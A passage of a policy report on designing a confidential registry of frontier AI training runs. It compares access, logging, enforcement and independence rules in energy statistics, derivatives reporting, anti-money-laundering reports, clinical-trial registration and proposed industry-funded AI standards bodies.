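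A regulator that promises confidentiality also has to keep the reports from the public. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign against nuclear power, asked the NRC for a series of INPO reports on significant events at nuclear plants. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act. INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without its consent. (In 2010 INPO renamed the product "INPO Operating Experience", as Andersen (2010), in *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*, records.)

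The NRC refused, citing the law's exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a test from 1974, an agency could generally use that exemption if release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain, or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information the government compels people to provide. It adopted an easier test for information they volunteer, allowing the agency to withhold anything the supplier would not customarily release to the public. INPO did not publish its event reports, so the NRC could keep them secret.

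The distinction rests on the fact that a volunteer can respond to publication by no longer sending reports, while a company under a legal duty has to continue. The court recognised, however, that publication might make compulsory information less reliable. Critical Mass objected that an agency with the power to demand reports could agree with an industry to leave them voluntary, just to keep them from the public. The court replied that the Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. That answers the legal objection, but agencies and industries still have an incentive to make such agreements.

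Under the 1992 ruling, Corvid's compulsory filings would have had less protection than INPO's voluntary reports. The dates of a future training run would probably have met the older test, because rivals could use them to time a launch. An account of a failed safeguard might not have met it, because embarrassment is not the same as competitive harm.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. This can include compulsory filings, so the distinction between voluntary and compulsory reports matters much less than it did in 1992.

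Corvid could still lose protection for a figure it had announced in a blog post, and a journalist could challenge the agency's reasons for withholding the rest. The same uncertainty would apply to incident reports filed under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill lacks California's express exemption.

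## Compulsory data in energy statistics, finance and clinical trials

Banks and drug companies must report certain data by law, unlike the pilots and airlines that report voluntarily to NASA and MITRE. The laws on energy statistics, derivatives trading, money laundering and clinical trials differ widely on who may see this compulsory data.

McKernon and colleagues cite registers of food plants, medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials as precedents for a register of AI models. They point out that even an ordinary company register requires each company to name an agent to accept legal papers, so that anyone suing it knows where to send them. These precedents support having a register but don't settle who should read it. That depends on the permitted grounds for access, whether anyone logs searches, whether the data may be used to punish, and whether they may be passed on.

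### Energy figures that need nobody's approval

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects energy data, including figures on oil stocks, power plants and fuel prices. It is part of the Department of Energy, but a 1977 law lets its head publish statistical reports and forecasts without anyone else in government approving their content. In a March press release, EIA (2026) described its work as "independent of approval by any other officer or employee" of the government.

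The energy secretary can't make EIA change a forecast, even one that petrol prices will rise before an election. But the secretary and Congress still influence the agency's budget and staffing, and its legal freedom to publish is less useful if it has too few people to prepare its reports. In early 2025 EIA lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees, and it dropped that year's edition of its international energy outlook.

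A 1974 law cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office also lets EIA demand data from facilities "engaged in … major energy consumption". Companies that ignore a mandatory survey risk fines of more than $10,000 a day.

How a company's answers can be used depends on what EIA promised when it collected them. On many of its forms, EIA warns companies that it may give their individual figures to other federal agencies, which may use them for regulation or law enforcement. In 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that EIA had to give company data to the department's Antitrust Division on request, so antitrust lawyers could question an oil company about figures it had reported for statistics.

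Other surveys come under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. An agency that collects data under the law's confidentiality pledge may use them only for statistics. It can't give a regulator identified data to build a case, and the public can't get them through the Freedom of Information Act. An employee who wilfully discloses them faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

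Researchers can still use the individual records, but only for statistical purposes. In December 2025, EIA proposed security agreements for this access. According to PRIA's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data*, applicants for access at the Washington headquarters must sign a data access agreement and a non-disclosure agreement, complete training and affirm that they are US citizens. They may also face a background check. EIA expects about 20 applicants a year.

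The pledge is strong, but Congress can change what it covers. EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) changed the wording because a 2015 law had extended federal cybersecurity screening to agencies' internet traffic. That exception was minor and defensible, but a later Congress could make a bigger one, so AI developers would have to consider how likely that is before relying on a similar pledge.

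### The survey of data centres

The US federal government does not yet measure how much electricity data centres use, so researchers have to estimate it. A Harvard-led study described in Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* used the locations, footprints and power capacity of 403 very large sites to reach an estimate of 82 terawatt-hours a year, about 2% of US electricity. In Oregon, the study's sites used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold in 2024, while an analysis for the state put all data centres at about 23% in 2025. Because the two figures cover different years and different sites, it is unclear how much of the gap is error.

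EIA began with three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. In a letter to Senator Warren the next month, EIA (2026) said it would run a second set of pilots in at least three more states, finish both sets by the end of September and then develop a mandatory national survey.

EIA published its proposal for that survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, about 1,400 in all. EIA estimates that the survey would take 12,200 hours of work a year, or less than nine hours and about $830 per site. It would publish only totals, under CIPSEA. EIA wants to run the survey in 2027 and is taking comments until 26 January. It promised a mandatory survey in its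 April letter, but does not say in the notice whether companies will have to answer.

Sites with several buildings that share power and cooling also count, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That should make it harder for an operator to avoid the survey by listing one large site as several small buildings.

Suppose Corvid's 100,000 chips are in one American data centre that draws 120 megawatts, including cooling. The site would be far above the threshold, and its form would help the auditor of Corvid's compute-use report check any claim about idle chips. But the auditor couldn't get the form from EIA, because checking one company is not a statistical purpose. The auditor would have to ask Corvid for its copy or for the electricity bills. If the law on AI reporting required developers to keep these records and show them to auditors, the auditor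 could do the check without EIA breaking its promise.

The form would also reveal little about AI unless EIA asked what the chips were used for. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) recommends that Congress require data centres to report the electricity used for training separately from that used for running models. The split would give a useful national figure and be much less sensitive than the dates of a training run. However, an operator that rents out its chips would have to ask its tenants for the split or estimate it.

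Two other sources may reveal individual sites sooner. On 1 December, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and sent it to President Trump, who had promised to sign it (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). The bill would require utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). 商傳媒 says the bill does this by changing the EIA's Form 861, the yearly survey of utilities.

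EIA already publishes Form 861 figures for individual utilities. If a small utility served only one data centre, the new figure would be that centre's electricity use, which EIA would be keeping secret on the other form. EIA could withhold such figures, but it would have to compare the two surveys before publishing either. 商傳媒 also reports that federal regulators have approved a plan for utilities to list customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, including in PJM, the large eastern grid. The register would include Corvid's site, and the grid's operators would see it by name.

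Texas's first survey of data centers' water use, in spring 2026, was voluntary. It brought answers for 92 facilities, under 16% of the 582 that the Texas Tribune had identified, according to SAN's *After silence from data centers, Texas asks again for water use numbers*. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit with more than 250 questions, run by the state's grid operator, and 95% of projects answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

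The two groups of projects differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but that difference can't explain all of such a large improvement. The companies were willing to tell the state a great deal as long as their neighbours and rivals couldn't read it. The governor's order promised to keep individual answers confidential. When the grid operator later asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, only six had agreed by 3 December.

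### Trades that regulators could not find

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company pays its debts. Before 2008, banks made most of these contracts privately with one another. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some people feared that firms which had sold insurance against its default would owe $400 billion. Regulators had no view of the whole market, but DTCC, a company that kept records of such contracts, could see that most of the claims cancelled out. The net payments came to about $5.2 billion.

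In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that all privately traded derivatives should be reported to trade repositories, which are central databases of contracts. The United States wrote this into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the European Union passed its own law in 2012. Most repositories are private companies that charge for their service. They hold the data but can't fine banks. This is the largest experiment so far in separating the body that collates data from the regulator.

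Regulators' access to trade records varies. *Authorities' Access to Trade Repository Data*, guidance published in 2013 by two international groups of central banks and securities regulators, bases access on each authority's job. A supervisor needs to see the named trades of the banks it supervises. An official investigating manipulation needs every trade in the market concerned, with names and times. A central bank watching for risks to the whole financial system may need to see how positions connect across many firms, but it can use totals or coded identities for some of its research.

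The same method would suit Corvid's filings. A cyber agency could see the cluster's location, and a testing institute could see the date the run should end. Officials reviewing the compute threshold could see the size of every run without the names. None of them would need a copy of the full file, though someone would have to update the permissions when a job changed.

Some parts of the system require strict logging of access. A 2016 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires repositories that hold data on securities-based derivatives to record each request and electronic connection from an outside authority, and the data that authority receives. If a confidential position leaked, investigators would have a list of the authorities that had seen it.

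Regulators can use the data to find and punish both market manipulation and bad reporting. In September 2023 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) announced penalties of $30 million for Goldman Sachs, $15 million for JPMorgan and $8 million for Bank of America over failures in swap reporting and related violations. The repositories could stay out of these cases because the CFTC could access the data and sue on its own.

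### The clause that kept regulators out

Sharing data across borders was supposed to be one of the main benefits of the repositories. A London trader can sell a New York bank protection against a German company's default, so each country's regulator sees only part of the risk. But the Dodd-Frank Act required a foreign regulator to agree to two conditions before a US repository could give it data: it had to keep the data confidential, and it had to indemnify the repository and the relevant US commission for the costs of any lawsuit over the data.

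Many public authorities can't legally accept unlimited liability of that kind. Suppose the Bank of England had asked for a list of trades, someone had leaked it, and an American bank had sued the repository. The Bank of England would have had to pay the costs, even though Parliament hadn't approved the spending. Foreign regulators refused to sign. The clause also applied to several American agencies, which had the same legal problem.

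Congress repealed the indemnity requirement in December 2015, more than five years after passing it, but kept the confidentiality requirement. The CFTC did not revise its access rules to match until 2018, so for most of a decade a one-sentence provision on legal costs obstructed cooperation that the G20 had agreed was urgent.

An AI registry could easily repeat this mistake. If Corvid trained a model in Texas and sold it in Europe, officials on both sides would want to compare filings. Requiring foreign officials to keep the data safe, with criminal penalties at home for leaks, protects the company. But if they had to agree to pay unlimited damages, probably no foreign official would ever see the filing. Drafters can find such clauses early by asking a few foreign authorities whether they could sign them.

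### Several databases, several versions

Access was of little use when the data were poor. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said that his staff couldn't find the "London Whale" in the agency's files. This was a group of trades that had lost JPMorgan more than $6 billion the year before, and it should have been easy for a new monitoring system to find.

Competition between repositories made the problem worse. Each repository could record the same trade in its own format, and regulators had to combine the records. In Europe both parties must report a trade, and they may choose different repositories. Suppose a French bank reports a swap of €10 million under one reference number while its Dutch partner reports it in dollars under another. Software that matches reports won't pair these two, and the regulator may count two swaps.

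The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the repositories, measured this in its first report on data quality, covering 2020. More than six years after reporting began, around 7% of reports came in late, and close to half of the open contracts had no matching report from the other side. The American rule usually requires only one party to report. This is cheaper, but it leaves no second report to compare, so a low number of visible mismatches there would be weak evidence that the data were right.

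The organisation that holds the data can also fail. In 2014, DTCC's European repository let a backlog grow until regulators were seeing some reports 62 days after they came in, instead of two. The delay affected 2.6 billion reports. In 2016, ESMA fined the company €64,000, its first penalty against a repository. The fine was small for a two-month delay in data on a market that can collapse in a week.

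Europe responded with stricter standards. Since April 2024, all reports there have had to use one technical format, with more fields and common rules for identifying a trade and the product traded. By then, companies had spent ten years building systems for the old rules, and they had to pay to change them.

With only a handful of developers, an AI registry has far fewer filings to reconcile, and one office could probably read them all by hand. Records could still conflict if the United States, Europe and South Korea each set up a collating body with its own definition of a run. The same model might then appear in two registers with different compute totals because only one counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. A shared reference number for each run would let officials see that both entries concern the same model. It would also be worth copying part of Europe's double reporting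 by having cloud providers routinely file their own records of chips and dates.

### Banks' suspicions and the people who search them

American banks must tell the government when they suspect a customer of a crime. If a customer who runs a small bakery deposits $9,500 in cash every other day and wires it abroad, the bank has to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The bank generally has 30 days to file the report and may not tell the baker about it. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, along with more than 20 million reports of large cash transactions.

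More than 14,000 people at hundreds of federal, state and local bodies can search the database. These bodies include police forces, tax investigators, bank supervisors and prosecutors. Each agency signs a memorandum with FinCEN that sets out who may search and for what purposes. An investigator doesn't need a warrant, or even a case against the person she is looking up, as long as the search serves an official purpose that the memorandum covers.

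FinCEN makes up for this mostly by checking searches afterwards. Its system records what each user looks up, and its staff inspect how agencies handle the data. The record could expose a police officer who searched for his ex-wife's account, but only if someone reviewed it. Checking works less well for several large federal agencies that download the reports in bulk. Once the FBI has copied the data into its own system, FinCEN has to rely on the FBI's log of searches.

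Even careful logging doesn't stop a trusted insider from leaking data. Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, gave a BuzzFeed reporter more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports. Journalists around the world used many of them for the "FinCEN Files" in 2020, and a court sentenced Edwards to six months in prison. The stories revealed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported to FinCEN. The public benefited from the leak, but it also exposed people who had not been charged with a crime.

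The government may use the reports to punish both the people named in them and the banks that file them. An investigator normally treats a report as a lead and then obtains the bank records as evidence, because the law forbids disclosing the report, even in most court cases. The law also protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports. An agency generally needs FinCEN's permission to pass on a report. FinCEN exchanges information with similar units in other countries, usually on condition that the recipient asks before using it in court.

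Unlike a statistical office, FinCEN can fine the banks that supply its data. In October 2024 it fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for leaving large parts of its business unmonitored and failing to report suspicious transactions. Other agencies, such as the bank supervisors, carry out day-to-day inspections.

### How much of it anyone uses

Fining banks for failing to report suspicious transactions, but not for reporting too many, encourages them to report almost anything. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents an economic model of this problem. A bank can't be sure which transactions are criminal, and it risks a fine for each criminal one it doesn't report. As the fine grows, the bank reports transactions it finds less suspicious. The important reports then arrive among so many unimportant ones that the government learns less than it would have with a smaller fine. Takáts suggests charging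 banks a fee per report, which would be hard to defend in public because it would seem to penalize banks for being honest.

The evidence on use is mixed. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72% had used banks' reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. That figure includes anyone who found the database useful even once, so it doesn't measure what share of the reports anyone needed. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, measured the share of suspicious activity reports that led to a follow-up from law enforcement. It was about 4% at the median bank in its sample.

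That figure probably understates the reports' value, since an investigator can read a report, or find a pattern across a hundred of them, without calling the bank. The institute also has an interest in a low figure, because its members would like to file fewer reports. The best evidence on whether the collection is worthwhile comes from search records kept to catch misuse. GAO used these records for cash transaction reports and found in 2024 that law enforcement had looked at only about 5% of those filed over ten years.

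Congress asked for better evidence in a 2020 law that requires the Justice Department to report each year on how it uses the data. GAO found in 2022 that the department's first report lacked the statistics needed to assess that use. Banks therefore still get little feedback on which reports helped.

A register of training runs is unlikely to attract too many reports, but a register of incidents might. If Corvid had to pay $2 million a day for missing a reportable event, as the AI Incident Reporting Act proposes, its lawyers might report every failed test and odd log entry. New York's DIGIT or the federal Commerce Department would then need enough engineers to find the report that mattered. Giving companies clear examples of what to leave out would help more than a larger fine, and so would telling each company which of its reports had been used.

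### A public register and an absent enforcer

Clinical trials come closest to the division of responsibilities in proposals for a collating body. The National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, receives the entries and checks results for obvious errors. It can't fine anyone; that power belongs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator.

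Companies and universities are tempted to publish only the trials in which a drug worked. A 2007 US law therefore requires them to register most trials of drugs and medical devices that come under US rules, and to submit the results within a year of finishing the main measurements, even if the trial failed. They can delay the results if the product is not yet on the market. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017.

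In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked whether trial sponsors had obeyed the law. They downloaded the whole register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and wrote software that worked out from each entry whether the law covered the trial and when its results were due. They counted results as reported on the day the sponsor submitted them, so time spent on the National Library of Medicine's checks did not count as a delay by the sponsor.

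Of the 4,209 trials due to report results, 1,722 (41%) had met the deadline, 964 had reported late, and 1,523 (36%) had reported no results. The compliance rate had stopped improving in July 2018. Companies had about three times the odds of complying that universities and hospitals had, and sponsors with many trials did better than those with few. The study relied on what sponsors had entered in the register, so incorrect dates could have put some trials in the wrong group, but hardly enough to change the overall findings.

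The FDA had not fined anyone. By law it can seek up to $10,000 for a violation, plus a further $10,000 a day (more now, after inflation) if the sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice. If the FDA had sent a notice for each of the 1,523 trials and no sponsor had complied, the penalties could have reached about $15 million a day. It sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, thirteen years after the law began requiring results.

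Compliance has improved slowly since then. A few years later, a public tracker run by the Oxford group behind the Lancet study showed that about three-quarters of due trials had reported results, some of them late. A 2022 audit by the inspector general of the US health department found that 37 of 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020 had reported late or not at all. The NIH could have withheld money from those researchers but had continued to fund new work. By 2024 the FDA had sent more than a hundred preliminary warnings and only a handful of formal notices, and had still imposed no fines.

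The FDA says that most sponsors who receive a preliminary warning then comply. This makes its inaction harder to excuse, because sending a letter takes little effort. The compliance rate also suggests that the size of the fine was not the main problem. The staff who could see which results were missing had no power to act. The agency that had the power had many larger duties, and this one did not lead to a drug approval or a factory inspection.

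Separation alone doesn't explain the failure, since the FDA could read the website as easily as anyone. A law could close the gap by requiring the register to send an automatic formal warning the day after a missed deadline, with a copy to the regulator and a date by which the regulator must act or publish its reasons for not acting. This would take almost no work because there are only a few AI developers to cover. They are also large, well-staffed companies, the kind that did best at reporting trials, so they would probably comply more often than a hospital running its first study.

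It mattered even more that the register was public. Three researchers in Oxford could measure how well an American regulator was enforcing the law because they could count every trial and every missing result. If ClinicalTrials.gov had been confidential, only the officials responsible could have done this. A confidential register of training runs would have the same weakness, but its holder could still publish how many filings were due, received on time, received late and missing, and the number of warnings and fines, without revealing any company's compute.

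### Who may look, and what they may do

A registry can apply different systems' rules to different parts of its contents. Corvid's name and legal contact could be public, like entries in a clinical trial registry, while its cluster's location could be available only to officials who need it for their jobs, with each access logged. CIPSEA's protection could cover figures collected purely for statistics. But it would be wrong for a notice of a training run, because it would prevent a regulator from using the filing to question the company or show that it lied.

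| System | Who may look | On what ground | Is the search logged? | May the data be used to punish? | May they be passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA surveys under CIPSEA | EIA staff and approved researchers | Statistical work only | Agreements and supervised access; the Act itself doesn't require a log of each search | No | Not in identifiable form, except for statistical work or with the company's consent |
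| Other EIA surveys | EIA; other federal agencies and Congress on request | Official use | No general rule for searches by the agencies that receive them | Yes | Yes, within government; EIA publishes some company figures |
| Trade repositories | Financial regulators and central banks | The authority's legal mandate, which sets how much it sees | Yes, under the SEC's rule for outside authorities | Yes | Yes, under confidentiality agreements; no indemnity in the US since 2015 |
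| Suspicious activity reports | FinCEN, and agencies that have signed a memorandum | An official purpose, such as an investigation; no warrant | Yes in FinCEN's system; bulk copies depend on the recipient's log | Yes, mainly as leads | Generally only with FinCEN's permission |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Anyone | None needed | No need, since the entries are public | Yes, by the FDA; the NIH can withhold funding | Yes, freely |

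## Can a separate collating body stay independent of rival developers?

Access rules protect Corvid and the public only if the people who apply them can refuse an improper request without losing their jobs. The request may come from the regulator that wants the data, the developers that supply it, or the government in power. Protecting staff from one of these does little to protect them from the others.

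NASA runs an aviation safety reporting system and keeps pilots' names from the FAA, but the FAA funds the system. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) takes no orders from the White House, but it is funded by the nuclear operators it reviews. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics depends on neither employers nor a regulator, yet President Trump dismissed its head in August 2025, with more than two years left in her four-year term, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

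An AI registry could produce equally unwelcome figures. A government that had announced a slowdown would not want to publish evidence that developers had since doubled their research compute.

### What separation could achieve

Pilots told NASA about mistakes they would have hidden from the FAA, and a developer might likewise be franker with an office that can't fine it. Frankness matters most where the office relies heavily on the company's honesty, as with an account of why a monitoring system failed or a judgement that a project was safety research. It matters less for total compute, which a developer can't easily understate if a cloud provider holds a second record.

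Confidentiality conflicts with a duty to warn. If staff had to forward every alarming report, Corvid's lawyers would write each one as though the regulator would read it. A law could reduce the conflict by dividing the filing. Dates, locations and quantities would go to the regulator with Corvid's name on them, while explanations of failures would stay with the collating body unless they revealed an urgent danger. NASA similarly forwards reports of crimes and accidents with names attached and removes the names from all other reports.

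A separate body could also save paperwork. From 2027 Corvid will have to deal with California, New York, Illinois, the European Commission and South Korea's ministry, each with its own form and deadline. One body could take a single filing and give each authority the parts its law entitles it to see. This is strictly an argument for a common form, which a regulator could also administer, but regulators may not trust one another enough for that. California has little reason to send its filings through a federal department while Congress considers a bill that would override California's law.

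The strongest argument for a separate holder is that the data include evidence about the regulator. If two of five developers file late and the regulator does nothing, the register reveals its inaction, as ClinicalTrials.gov revealed the FDA's. If the regulator held that register in confidence, the officials who had failed to act would also decide whether anyone found out. A separate holder would have less reason to hide the failure, but it alone would control the figures and might want to hide its own mistakes.

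### What separation could break

ClinicalTrials.gov also illustrates the best objection to a separate body, which is that it may see a problem and be unable to act on it. Automatic notices would help, and a legislature could also let the body demand a missing page or charge a late fee. Those powers would do little to discourage candour, since the body would punish a developer for failing to file and would not use the contents of the filing against it.

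Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for clinical trials. Corvid's cluster performs about 2.4 × 10^25 useful operations a week, more than twice the EU's threshold, so a lot of training can happen during a week spent on permissions. But reporting schedules can cause much longer delays than separation does. If a run starts on the first day of a quarter and the report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, officials will first read about it on day 120. Corvid's March run would be over by then. A week for the handover would add about 6% to that delay, whereas requiring notice before training would remove most of it.

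The hardest objection to answer is that the body would depend on very few companies. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers, and if one of them stopped cooperating, FINRA would lose a tiny fraction of its data and income. If one of five AI developers did the same, the collating body could lose its records of half the compute it was meant to track. A law can compel companies to file and to pay, but the body would still have to attract good engineers, and most people who understand these filings work for the companies or would like to. Regulators have that problem too, but a small records office would probably find it harder to recruit than a regulator with its own testing laboratory, and that difference counts against separation.

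### Four possible homes

A legislature could put the registry in a unit inside the regulator, a separate public agency, a non-profit contractor or a body that the developers fund.

A unit inside the regulator is the most common choice so far. New York's DIGIT and the EU's AI Office both work this way. ARI's blueprint does too, and it adds a standing team of examiners like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. The examiners would already know how Corvid organises its work when it reported an odd figure. Public funding can protect such a unit from the developers, but the unit has no independence from the regulator and little from the government.

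A separate public agency, such as a statistical office, can refuse the regulator's requests and doesn't need the developers' money. But it is vulnerable to the government, which proposes its budget and may dismiss its head. In 2025, the Energy Information Administration lost much of its staff, though it kept its legal right to publish.

A non-profit contractor, such as MITRE, which handles flight data for the FAA, can pay salaries that civil service rules would not allow. Almost everything else depends on the contract, which could forbid the contractor to take money from developers and run for ten years, so that it outlasts a president. But officials can write a weaker contract, or decline to renew a good one, with much less public attention than Congress gets when it changes a law. Airlines also sit on the board that decides how MITRE may use their data, and AI developers would probably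 ask for seats on a similar board.

An industry-funded body would have the most money and could hire the fastest. It would be well protected from a hostile government but vulnerable to pressure from its members.

### The brokers' model

The best-known plan for an industry-funded AI body comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), he called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted it working before the end of the year.

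Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and other dangerous capabilities. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would revise the tests about every three months and eventually write its own, which developers could not see in advance and train for. Industry would provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

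Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on the body's benchmarks instead of by their training compute, so a developer would have nothing to submit until it had a model to test. To run a registry as well, the body would need separate authority to demand compute data.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). TechCentral describes the proposed board as majority-independent, but in his own text Hassabis promises only that it would include independent experts and open-source representatives, which would allow an industry majority.

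Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they would change how it is funded. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the US standards institute on AI. They compare the plan to credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid rating firms to grade the bonds they were selling. A rating firm that graded harshly could lose the next job to a competitor. A collating body would have less opportunity to favour developers, since it records figures instead of awarding grades, and Corvid couldn't take its filing elsewhere. But its staff would still have to decide how hard to press Corvid about a figure that looked wrong.

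Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a good board is enough. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members, but they warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. Suppose a board has five public members and four from industry. If one of the five starts advising a developer for a fee, the board still officially has a public majority, but members with industry ties now outnumber those without them.

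Unlike its counterparts in finance, a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues would set up separate levels of disclosure from the first day: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A registry that held no models would be a less valuable target, but it would also need to decide early who may read what.

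Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to separate the sources of money. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the testing. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. In a registry, neutral money would pay the people who decide what counts as capabilities research, while developers could pay for the logging software. Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from.

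### What became of the plan

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news report based on American coverage, the draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did more.

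On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that nobody has explained how it would enforce them. By early December there was no sign of a launch.

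SAFA would lack the features that give FINRA its power. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so FINRA can bar a dishonest broker from the business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. But a developer that disliked a SAFA decision could leave. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) also concludes from finance that self-regulators can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight.

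The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, goes even less far. Each company chooses and pays its own outside auditor, and an independent committee of its own board reads the results. The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no standards for the auditor's independence, names no federal agency to supervise it and doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and said they aimed to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

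### Money and staff

A collating body could take charitable money instead of industry money, but in AI the two overlap. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety, claims that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that this makes those organisations reluctant to criticise the company. The group was campaigning against Anthropic at the time, and its claim is too strong. Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends a Facebook co-founder's fortune, has long been one of the field's largest funders. The concern is better founded for the future, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. A co-founder with 1% of the company would have about $12 billion to donate.

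Evaluators can also depend on a developer without taking a grant. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's computing credits when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. There is no evidence that the credits influenced its findings, and OpenAI's limits on what METR could examine mattered more. A collating body with a legal right to the data would avoid such limits, even if developers paid for its computers.

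People often move between these organisations. Ziosi and colleagues list 18 writers and advisers for their report on California's law, six of whom had changed jobs by the time it came out. Two went to Coefficient Giving, and one each to Anthropic, OpenAI, California's Office of Emergency Services and a British research institute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined Anthropic, had co-written the 2023 proposal for a national registry. These moves don't show whether anyone softened a conclusion, but they do show how few people a registry could hire who had no past or future connection to a developer.

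SAFA's planners have the same difficulty. According to 李, they have considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The group had not yet contacted some of the people under discussion. If Barnes accepted, the head of a leading evaluator would be advising a developer-created organisation that planned to certify evaluators.

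Staff who leave an oversight body can take confidential data to their new employer, as happened in accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audits of American listed companies. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired some of the board's staff and through them obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. One of the leakers was still working for the board and hoped KPMG would hire him. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million over the lists and cheating on training exams. In an AI registry, the equivalent would be an analyst telling Corvid which of its projects the auditors were about to sample.

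A ban on working for a developer for two years after leaving would protect most of the data, because few training dates are still sensitive by then. It would also make recruitment harder, so the body would have to offer better pay or a real career, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Staff can also come to share a company's point of view without wanting a job there, especially if they spend every day with its engineers. This is less of a risk for a collating body than for an inspectorate, because its analysts compare all the developers on the same question and don't need to work in any one company's offices.

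### How rivalry helps and hurts

Competitors can be good informants because they hear about one another's chip orders from suppliers and about large projects from job applicants. If Corvid knew that a rival had leased a new site in Ohio, and the rival's share of a published total looked too small, Corvid would have good reason to tell the collating body. The body could then check the rival's filing, but it shouldn't reveal the filing to Corvid.

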